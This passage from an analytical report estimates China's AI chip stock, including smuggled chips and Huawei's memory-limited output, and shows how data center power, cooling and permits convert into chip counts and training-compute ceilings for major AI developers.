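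Trade records are least reliable for the shipments that matter most here. In June 2026 Malaysian officials at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers with AI chips that had been declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). A $12.2 million shipment intercepted later in the year was labeled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). A search for server codes would have missed both. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, added Chinese government records to Southeast Asian trade data, which helped it trace restricted chips to universities and research institutes.

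### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, looked for smuggled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Where sellers mentioned their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual cards. That implied roughly 100,000 H100s in stock in December 2024, although CNAS called these data patchy and likely unreliable. CNAS also multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each might sell in a year, and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 20,000 to 800,000.

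ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count compute from every channel. Analyst Aqib Zakaria extended the CNAS smuggling estimate through 2025 and got a cumulative total of 452,000 H100e, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

Epoch AI's estimate is higher, at 660,000 H100e through 2025, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The yearly estimates are about 160,000 for 2024 and 480,000 for 2025, which don't add up exactly to the total because they are medians. Epoch AI blended two estimates, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

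For the first, Epoch AI listed every publicly alleged diversion from 2024 and 2025, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that. One is Megaspeed, and in the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers, though the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Epoch AI reduced the figures for both cases to account for the chance that the chips never arrived, then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling.

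Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the number of detected chips to estimate the true total. Epoch AI assumed that reporters and investigators had detected about 25% of diverted chips, with a range of 10% to 80%. It based the figure partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. At 10%, the true total is ten times the detected one, and at 80% it is 1.25 times. The resulting median was 530,000 H100e.

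The second estimate followed the CNAS method, with 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 and sales of 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year. Its median was 700,000 H100e, and its interval ran up to 2.3 million. Averaging the two estimates' simulated values produced a narrower interval than either estimate's own. That would be justified if their errors were unrelated, but both rely heavily on press investigations, and some of the same chips probably appear in both.

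Agreement among the three published estimates is only weak evidence that they are right, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS model. All three are consistent with hundreds of thousands of chips having been smuggled.

### Why memory limits Huawei's output

An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HBM consists of stacks of memory chips, mounted beside the processor, that supply data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Export controls restrict China's access to both processors and HBM.

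China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Blablová and Rahman cite yields (the share of chips that work) below 50% at SMIC, compared with 90% at TSMC. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

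Huawei avoided the manufacturing limit for a while. McGuire reports that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million processor dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and each Huawei 910C chip uses two. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before US controls on memory took effect. A teardown of a 910C found a TSMC processor and Korean memory.

SMIC has since expanded. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimates its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculates that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend dies. That leaves memory as the tighter limit, and Epoch AI uses it to estimate how many chips Huawei can finish. For each source of memory, it divides the supply by the amount each chip needs:

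- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that isn't HBM
- 430,000 older 910Cs with stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC
- 80,000 more 950DTs with newly smuggled HBM

The total for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei's own target was also 1.5 million chips. More than 40% of the total computing power is in 950PRs, which Huawei designed for reading prompts during inference and which are poorly suited to training.

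Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026, so its projection for 2028 starts from Chinese-made HBM alone:

| Year and memory supply | Huawei output (H100e) | Nvidia output (H100e) | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | 23 million | under 4% |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | about 120,000 | 23 million | about 0.5% |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | nearly 100 million | about 1% |
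| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | nearly 100 million | about 11% |

The reason for the gap between Nvidia and Huawei changes from 2026 to 2028. In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. By 2028, Nvidia's memory lead shrinks to 11 times as CXMT expands, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. The last row of the table is a stress test that would require more than $40 billion of smuggled memory in a single year, which Epoch AI calls implausible.

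### What would three million H200s add?

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100 and better memory. McGuire, who opposed the decision, calculated the effect of three million H200s in 2026 by comparing them with two scenarios for Huawei's chip production. In the median scenario, Huawei makes 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. The aggressive scenario doubles each figure.

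Three million H200s equal three million H100e, while the four million Ascend 950s that Huawei would make in 2027 in the aggressive scenario equal only about two million H100e. McGuire concluded that the imports would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce domestically in any year until 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance divided the imported chips equally, each would get 750,000, nearly three times as many as the largest data center held at the time.

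IFP's think tank study *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the US rule issued in January 2026 could permit sales of up to one million chips to China. Far fewer have been sold so far because China has withheld approval for large-scale imports, which left about 600,000 H200s sitting in Hong Kong by November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Crawford's *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (2026) relays a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each received roughly 10,000 chips. A ceiling for the next year has to allow for the chips in Hong Kong, since Beijing could approve them all at once.

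### The case for faster Chinese growth

Past forecasts have been too low. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. McGuire's aggressive scenario, which he described as double the highest public estimates, had Huawei making 800,000. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. By that estimate, anyone who used the Commerce Department's figure as a ceiling would have underestimated production by a factor of four.

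Huawei isn't the only supplier. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that Cambricon shipped 142,000 accelerators in 2025 and lists half a dozen smaller makers. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham estimates that the run used about 10^25 FLOP and finds the claim technically plausible.

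Memory production could also grow quickly. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 under the optimistic assumption that China reaches two million memory wafers a month by the end of that year and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would still trail Nvidia, as Epoch AI concludes, but a ceiling on training compute depends on the absolute number of chips, and 12 to 18 million H100e is most of what the world had bought by the end of 2025.

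The main reason for doubt is that the 2025 surprise came largely from foreign parts. Huawei relied on TSMC processors and Korean memory, and it is using up the last of them. Its output after 2026 depends on how fast CXMT can learn to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and on smuggling, which is hard to predict.

### China's stock in 2026

Epoch AI's smuggling report implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Including smuggled chips raises the total to about 1.9 million (range 1.5 to 2.8 million). This is consistent with China's 10% share in Epoch AI's import database, given a world total of about 20 million H100e, but the two figures share some inputs.

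The additions in 2026 are more speculative. For Huawei, the table below uses McGuire's median scenario as the low case, Epoch AI's median as the central case, and 6% of Nvidia's output, the top of Epoch AI's range, as the high case. It adds a quarter of Huawei's output for other Chinese makers, because Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of domestic production. It also assumes smuggling continues at its 2025 rate, with that year's interval. The high case further assumes Beijing lets in the chips from Hong Kong before the end of the year.

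| Source (million H100e) | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic production through 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Smuggled chips through 2025 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.6 |
| Huawei, 2026 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.4 |
| Other Chinese makers, 2026 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Legal H200 imports, 2026 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Smuggled chips, 2026 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 1.3 |
| **Total at the end of 2026** | **2.5** | **3.5** | **6.5** |

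China would then have 5% to 13% of a world stock of 50 million H100e. The items are unlikely to all be at their high values at once, so 6.5 million is a cautious upper estimate. It could still be too low, because it excludes chips rented abroad and treats the first row as exact. Some of the newest chips won't be running yet.

At 35% utilization with 8-bit numbers, 3.5 million H100e could perform about 2×10^28 FLOP in 100 days. No Chinese company could use that much compute to train a model, because the chips are spread among dozens of developers and many of the chips are used to serve users. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, or roughly 8,000 H100e if they are Ascend 950s. Meituan's 50,000 chips were probably similar to the Ascend 910B, which would make them equivalent to about 19,000 H100e, or half a percent of the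 national total. Even Huawei's own data center at Horinger has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center.

The national total is the right starting point for estimating what the Chinese government could do if it took control of every chip in the country, although chips from different makers are hard to combine in one training run. Estimating what a single company could do requires evidence about that company, and little is available. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the available data on Chinese clusters as lower bounds because the data include only verified systems. Each company's share can also change faster than the national total. If Beijing released the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong and four companies split them equally, each would gain 150,000 H100e, about eight times the computing power of Meituan's cluster.

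## How is a facility's power capacity turned into a number of chips?

A company can keep its chip purchases secret, but it can't easily hide the power supply and cooling equipment the chips need. An H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, nearly all of which becomes heat that the building must remove. An analyst who knows how much electricity a building can use, or how much heat it can remove, can therefore estimate how many chips it holds. This estimate is less precise than the company's own count, but for owners such as Huawei it is often the best evidence available.

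### From the grid connection to the chips

Only part of the electricity that reaches a data center gets to the AI chips. Total facility power is the most that the whole site can use at once. Cooling, lighting and electrical losses take some of it, and the rest, called IT power, runs the computing equipment. Most IT power goes to the AI servers, and some to storage and networking. Inside each server, the AI chips share power with ordinary processors, memory and fans.

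The calculation removes these overheads one at a time. Most of the typical values below come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of AI data centers, which covers perhaps half of the world's AI computing capacity. The example is a 100-megawatt (MW) facility full of GB200s, chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

| Quantity | Calculation | Typical value | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total facility power | Grid connection plus on-site generation, less any spare capacity | Depends on the site | 100 MW |
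| IT power | Facility power ÷ peak PUE | 1.2 for hyperscalers, 1.4 for others | 71 MW |
| AI server power | IT power ÷ IT overhead | 1.14 | 63 MW |
| Number of chips | Server power ÷ server power per chip | 1,275 W for an H100, 1,833 W for a GB200 | 34,200 |
| H100-equivalents | Chips × speed relative to an H100 | 2.53 for a GB200 | 86,500 |

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computers use. Companies usually report it as an average over a year. Google's data centers averaged 1.09 in 2025, while a survey of data centers of at least 30 MW found an average of 1.44. A capacity calculation should use the peak value, which is somewhat higher because cooling systems use the most power on hot days. If the facility in the example had a peak PUE of 1.2, it could hold 17% more chips.

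The choice of overheads can matter more than that. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which covers an older dataset of GPU clusters, uses an average PUE (1.14 for specialized AI facilities in 2023) and no separate allowance for storage and other equipment outside the servers. By that formula, 100,000 H100s need about 145 MW of facility power. The newer values, with a peak PUE of 1.4, give 203 MW. For a given facility power, the older formula therefore gives 40% more chips. Lower overheads are the safer assumption when calculating a ceiling.

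Product names can cause a bigger error. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, and a standard rack holds 36 superchips, or 72 GPUs. In Epoch AI's experience, a company that reports 50,000 GB200s usually means 50,000 GPUs, so reading the number as superchips would double the chip count.

### Contracted, installed and drawn power

News reports often give a data center's size in megawatts without specifying whether the figure is contracted, installed or drawn power. Contracted power is what a utility has agreed to supply, possibly years from now. Installed power is what the equipment on site can handle today. Drawn power is what the site is using. Companies also announce capacity they haven't built.

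Announcements tend to run ahead of construction. The developer of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But satellite images from earlier that month, included in the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, show that builders had not finished laying the foundations.

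Estimates based on the power a site draws, by contrast, undercount its chips. Epoch AI puts the average consumption of large AI data centers at 60% to 80% of their capacity, because chips sit idle at times and some are always down for maintenance. If an analyst takes a site's average draw from its electricity bill and divides it by the peak power of a chip, the result will miss 20% to 40% of the chips. To avoid undercounting, the analyst needs to multiply the draw by as much as 1.7.

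Installed power is the best starting point for a ceiling on what a developer can do now, but it can fall temporarily. In September 2025, workers at Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis, were replacing the cooling equipment, and a new substation wasn't yet connected. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* cut its estimate of the site's operating capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100e, then restored it in November, though the chips had presumably been there all along.

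### Substations, turbines and generators

A substation converts high-voltage electricity from the grid to a voltage the site can use. In satellite images of American sites, substations appear as gray yards with transformers and steel frames. Their size gives a rough idea of their capacity. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published a planned capacity of 150 MW for one substation. The Federation of American Scientists report infers from the similar size of a second substation that it could supply about the same, and the utility's documents show that xAI had requested another 150 MW. The first substation turned out to supply 142 MW.

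A grid connection can badly understate a site's power capacity if the owner also generates electricity on site. In May 2025, Colossus 1 was receiving 150 MW from the grid. With a peak PUE of 1.4, that would run about 74,000 H100s, but 200,000 H100s and H200s had been online there since February. Gas turbines supplied much of the remaining power. Aerial photographs in April showed 35 turbines, although xAI had permission for only 15.

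Mississippi's regulator had issued a permit for 41 permanent generators totaling 1.2 gigawatts (GW) at xAI's second data center, Colossus 2, but as of May 2026 xAI had installed none of them. The site had no grid power and ran entirely on other turbines. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, counted about 59 of these, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. Some were on trailers, and the regulator exempts trailer-mounted units from permits for up to a year. An estimate based on the permit alone would have been roughly right by luck, while adding the permitted capacity to that of the visible turbines would have given almost twice the right figure.

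Turbines can also be spare capacity, and batteries only store energy. Colossus 1 now has 300 MW from the grid, 198 MW of turbines and 120 MW of batteries. The grid and turbines together could support about 356 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4, close to the 340 MW that Epoch AI estimates. Counting the batteries as well would raise the figure to about 440 MW.

Most data centers also have backup diesel generators. Because diesel exhaust pollutes the air, owners generally need an air quality permit that lists every generator. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), a draft permit document from Nebraska's environment department, covers a Google data center in Omaha, with Westwood Solutions as the applicant. For the first two buildings, it lists 81 large generators that can burn fuel at a combined rate of about 590 MW. Diesel generators turn roughly 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity,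 so these could supply about 240 MW. That is about a quarter more than the two buildings need, since Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists them at 158 MW of IT power, or about 190 MW of facility power.

Estimating a site's power capacity from its backup generators is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers often back up only part of their load. *The Role of Natural Gas in Google's Data Center Expansion* describes a Texas campus with 933 MW of gas turbines but only 519 MW of diesel backup. Backup generator capacity is therefore not an upper limit on the power a site can use.

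Permits are most useful for seeing what a company intends to build. In July 2026 the Nebraska agency's successor, the Department of Water, Energy, and Environment, announced in *Westwood Solutions LLC* that it proposed to let the Omaha site add 76 main generators and 24 cooling towers. It is hard to tell how many buildings that means, because if they were equipped like the first two, 24 towers would serve more than three buildings but 76 generators would serve fewer than two.

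### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Cooling equipment is often the best visible evidence of how much power a building's computers can use, because a building with dense AI servers needs far more cooling than a warehouse or an ordinary data center. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its visible features, using a statistical model fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.

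The analyst first identifies the type of cooling unit. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small fans, and the model estimates their capacity from the number of fans. Cooling towers, which evaporate water, have a few large fans, so fan diameter matters. The analyst multiplies the capacity of one unit by the number of units to get the total heat the site can remove. That total includes heat from power supplies and lighting as well as computers, so the analyst divides it by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE gives total facility power.

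Misidentifying the type of cooling unit can make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI applied its cooling tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. The units were actually air-cooled condensers. A fan on a cooling tower can remove much more heat than a similar fan that only blows air, because evaporating water carries away a lot of heat.

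The model doesn't work at all for some buildings. Amazon's standard data centers, for example, have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Satellite images also can't show how fast the fans turn or how hot the water is. Manufacturers' data suggest that, depending on such conditions, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or twice what the model predicts.

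### How well do the estimates hold up?

In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, such as an estimate from a known number of chips, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which weakens this test. Further analysis suggests that 80% of the model's IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would then be between 71 and 140 MW in four cases out of five. If the errors are symmetrical, about one site in ten has more than 1.4 times its estimated power.

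The Omaha data center is one of the model's best matches, but its published description seems to contain a mistake. Epoch AI reports that seven cooling towers on one building have a modeled capacity of 210.5 MW. The permit gives a flow of 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which implies 212 MW at the standard rate of 3 gallons per minute for each ton of cooling and 4,396 watts per ton.

However, NDEE says that flow is the total for 14 towers on two buildings, so one building has about 106 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's page on the site lists 79 MW of IT power per building, which fits the lower figure much better, and Cleanview lists the first building at 87 MW. The model's estimate of 210.5 MW is still a good match if it covers both buildings, but it is too high by a factor of two if it covers only seven towers.

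Even 106 MW is a lot of cooling for 79 MW of computers. One of the seven towers may be a spare. The other six could remove about 91 MW of heat, or 1.15 times the IT power, which is a plausible cooling overhead.

There is more evidence for Stargate Abilene, a data center in Texas that OpenAI uses. Epoch AI compared six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW. Using the top of the range would have raised the power figure by 29%.

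The choice of 147 MW looks sound. Crusoe, the site's developer, disclosed that each building holds 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. At the typical values for GB200s, these would need 104 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* uses Crusoe's figure of 103 MW. Oracle, which owns the chips, said in September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 103 MW each. All eight buildings would need about 1,180 MW of facility power, slightly less than the 1,200 MW that the site's two substations can supply.

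The substations are a worse guide to the site's power use while it was growing. Epoch AI judged that a 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at peak. Either on-site gas turbines made up the difference or the buildings were not using their full capacity.

Colossus 2 offers another test because SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed both its chips and its power in a financial filing. The filing reported a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s with 210 MW of "compute power", or 1,909 watts per chip. That is closer to a GB200's typical server power (1,833 watts) than to its IT power (2,090 watts), so Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes the phrase to mean server power. With later expansions, the total came to about 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power, by June 2026. Estimates of IT power were about 850 MW based on the cooling equipment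 and about 900 MW based on the turbines. The three IT power figures are within about 11% of one another.

### Why chips per megawatt depend on the generation

Knowing a building's IT power is not enough to find its computing power, because newer chips usually do more operations for the same energy. The following values come from Epoch AI's server data and the 1.14 overhead:

| Chip | IT power per chip | Speed (H100e) | H100e per MW of IT power |
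|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 1.00 | 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 0.66 | 750 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2,216 W | 2.53 | 1,140 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 2.53 | 1,210 |

A building with 100 MW of IT power could therefore hold 69,000 H100e if filled with H100s, or 121,000 if filled with GB200s. The GB300 is newer than the GB200 but would provide fewer H100e in the same building, because it uses more power for the same 8-bit speed.

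Analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from who owns the facility and when it opened. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, Epoch AI assumes the TPU models Google was receiving one quarter earlier. Epoch AI acknowledges a risk of circular reasoning, because some of its estimates of chip ownership come from its data center estimates. It tries to avoid this by using only independent evidence for each type of estimate.

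If the chips could be anything from H100s to GB200s, that alone adds uncertainty of about a factor of 1.3 on either side of the midpoint. Combining this with the factor of 1.4 uncertainty in IT power gives a total factor of about 1.55, assuming the errors are independent. To calculate a ceiling, the analyst should assume the most efficient chips the owner could have obtained.

### Google Omaha and Huawei Horinger

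Google's Omaha site has three buildings with the same estimated IT power. The newest holds almost three times as much computing power as the oldest. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, opened over roughly the same period:

| Site | Began operating | IT power | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omaha, Building 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 | 510 |
| Omaha, Building 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 | 610 |
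| Omaha, Building 3 | June 2026 | 79 MW | 111,000 | 1,410 |
| **Omaha, total** | | **237 MW** | **199,000** | **840** |
| **Horinger, three buildings** | June 2025 to August 2026 | **170 MW** | **81,000** | **480** |

Horinger has 72% of Omaha's IT power but only 41% of its computing power. Most of the difference comes from Omaha's third building. Huawei's chips are about as efficient as the ones Google probably installed in early 2024, but Google has since switched to more efficient ones. The comparison depends heavily on this inference about chip types. If Google had filled the third building with the same mix as the second, Omaha would have about 136,000 H100e.

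The Horinger estimate involves more guesswork. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. The cooling model gives 286 MW of IT power for the remaining four buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies this by about 76%, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger development zone, which gives 216 MW. The three buildings operating by August 2026 account for 170 MW.

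Cottier and Bye use Huawei's sales and a four-month lag between sale and use to infer that these three buildings contain about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. The 910Cs would be roughly 11% of all that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, which seems reasonable for its flagship site. The 90% interval for the site's computing power is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e.

The 76% adjustment makes sense for a best estimate but not for a ceiling, because it describes the whole zone and Huawei may have filled its AI buildings completely. In that case, the three buildings would hold about 107,000 H100e.

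Cottier and Bye put Horinger's computing power at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center. They used an estimate of 1.11 million H100e for Colossus 2, which Epoch AI has since raised to 1.48 million, so the figure is now about 5.5%. Colossus 2 has about seven times as much IT power as Horinger and about 18 times as much computing power.

Differences in efficiency could widen such gaps further. A later building at Horinger, which Epoch AI expects to open in February 2028, will reportedly use Ascend 950s. Its projected computing power works out to about 270 H100e per MW, less than the site has now. Epoch AI projects about 3,800 H100e per MW for Google's next building in Omaha, expected in early 2028. Both figures are forecasts about chips that the companies haven't yet installed, but they show that a building's power capacity is a poor guide to its future computing power.

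### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

The same method works for a whole company if it discloses its total power. OpenAI reported 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. OpenAI didn't specify whether these figures were IT power or facility power. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they were IT power, the more common measure in the technology industry. After allowing for rounding and possible errors in OpenAI's figure, Epoch AI arrives at a median estimate of 1,950 MW of IT power at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

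Epoch AI then estimates which chips used that power. OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia chips and rents them on long contracts, so its older chips stay in use as the fleet grows. Epoch AI therefore assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year contained the same mix of chips that Nvidia had been selling shortly before. It splits the added power among chip types according to that mix, divides each type's share by the IT power per chip to get the number of chips, and converts that number to H100e.

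The result is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The same model gives 384,000 for the end of 2024, which implies that OpenAI added about 1,040 H100e per megawatt of new capacity during 2025, between the values for H100s and GB200s. The total would be 1.34 million if all 1,950 MW had powered H100s and 2.36 million if it had all powered GB200s.

OpenAI's cloud spending provides a check on the power estimate. Reported spending of $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, converted at rental prices at the time, implies 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, 6% less than the power estimate. The two methods agreed less closely for the end of 2024, when spending implied 506,000 H100e, about a third more than power did. Epoch AI trusts the power estimate more because OpenAI disclosed its capacity at the end of each year, whereas annual spending doesn't show how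 fast the company was spending in December.

The spending check also suggests that OpenAI's 1.9 GW figure did not refer to facility power. If it did, OpenAI would have had just over 1 million H100e, below the spending estimate's interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million.

Anthropic's power capacity is harder to convert into a number of chips because its fleet mixes Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium2s, but the mix has little effect on its estimated total compute. Epoch AI found that raising the Trainium2 share of Anthropic's power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million H100e. The uncertainty about Anthropic's total power, 1.0 to 1.9 GW, affects the estimate much more.

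Under the earlier assumptions of 100 days, 8-bit numbers and 35% utilization, OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e could perform about 1.0×10^28 FLOP, or 1.3×10^28 at the top of the interval. This estimate treats chips in many data centers, rented from several cloud companies, as one machine.

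## Can all of an actor's chips work on a single run?

Treating a whole fleet as one machine is a strong assumption, because the chips in a training run can't work independently. Each training step processes a batch of text, often millions of tokens long, and ends with an update to the model's parameters. The chips must combine their results before the next step begins.

### How developers divide the work

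*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide a training run, which developers usually combine. In one, data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the whole model and processes part of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups combine their gradients, the numbers used to update each parameter. In another, pipeline parallelism, each group holds a different set of layers, and the text passes through the groups in order.

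Tensor parallelism splits the calculation inside each layer across chips, which must repeatedly add up their partial results. Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many alternative subnetworks called experts. It puts experts on different chips, and each token goes to one or a few experts.

These methods move very different amounts of data. The table applies Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas to a model with 100 layers and about 120 billion parameters, trained on batches of 4 million tokens. Each row shows one method used alone to split the work eight ways, and the expert row assumes eight experts per layer.

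| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Numbers exchanged per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Intermediate results | Between groups of layers | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | Gradients | Once per step | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Intermediate results | At every layer | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results | Four times per layer | 138 trillion |

Tensor parallelism moves about 80 times as much data as data parallelism, and delay slows it much more. Suppose each exchange took 24 milliseconds, about the time light takes to travel through 4,800 km of optical fiber. Data parallelism would need one exchange per training step, but tensor parallelism would need 400, which would add almost 10 seconds of waiting. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside a single server or rack, where an exchange takes about 10 microseconds.

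Pipeline parallelism moves little data, but each group of chips sits idle while it waits for work from the group before it. With eight groups and a batch cut into eight pieces, a simple schedule leaves the chips idle 47% of the time. Cutting the batch into 64 pieces reduces idle time to 10%, and newer schedules can almost eliminate it.

### Cluster, site and fleet ceilings

An analyst can calculate three ceilings on training compute, depending on which chips could plausibly work together. The cluster ceiling includes chips already networked for one job, the site ceiling includes all chips at one location, and the fleet ceiling includes every chip the developer can use.

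Colossus 2 shows how much the estimates for a single cluster and a whole site can differ. Its first cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, or 278,000 H100e, could perform 1.7×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 8-bit precision and 35% utilization. The whole site now has 1.475 million H100e, according to Epoch AI, which gives 8.8×10^27 FLOP under the same assumptions. The larger figure assumes that the later chips can work with the first cluster on a single run, but Epoch AI warns that the buildings on a site may not be networked together.

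Poor networking is a weak reason to lower the ceiling on next year's training compute, though. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that an owner can upgrade an inadequate network for about 10% to 20% of the system's total cost. The cluster ceiling is therefore most useful for estimating a run that has already happened.

The next table compares site and fleet ceilings at the end of 2025, using fleet estimates from Epoch AI and site estimates from its data on record-holding data centers. The figure for Meta's Prometheus site is from mid-January 2026.

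| Developer | Largest site | Site (H100e) | Share of fleet | Site ceiling (FLOP) | Fleet ceiling (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | 21% | 2.2×10^27 | 1.0×10^28 |
| Google DeepMind | New Albany | 210,000 | 13% | 1.3×10^27 | 9.5×10^27 |
| Anthropic | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 39% | 2.8×10^27 | 7.1×10^27 |
| Meta's lab | Prometheus | 410,000 | 41% | 2.5×10^27 | 6.0×10^27 |
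| SpaceXAI | Colossus 1 or 2 | 280,000 | 45% | 1.7×10^27 | 3.7×10^27 |

Fleet ceilings were two to eight times as high as site ceilings. The true gap was probably wider for OpenAI, which shares Fairwater Atlanta with Microsoft, and for DeepMind, which shares Google's sites with the rest of the company.

Fleet estimates for late 2026 are rougher, but the shares seem to have changed little. New Carlisle has grown to 818,000 H100e. If Anthropic's third-quarter spending paid for about 2.1 million H100e, the site again holds 39% of the company's fleet. OpenAI's largest site is now Stargate Abilene, with about 1.02 million H100e. OpenAI has committed to spending roughly three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025. If its fleet also triples, to about 5 million H100e, Abilene will hold about a fifth of it.

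A site can also hold more chips than any one company using it has. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, so the site ceiling may be more than any one of them could use.

### The largest sites since 2024

The largest data center in August 2024 had about 80,000 H100e. The record has since increased about 18-fold:

| Date | Largest known site | Computing power (H100e) |
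|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 |

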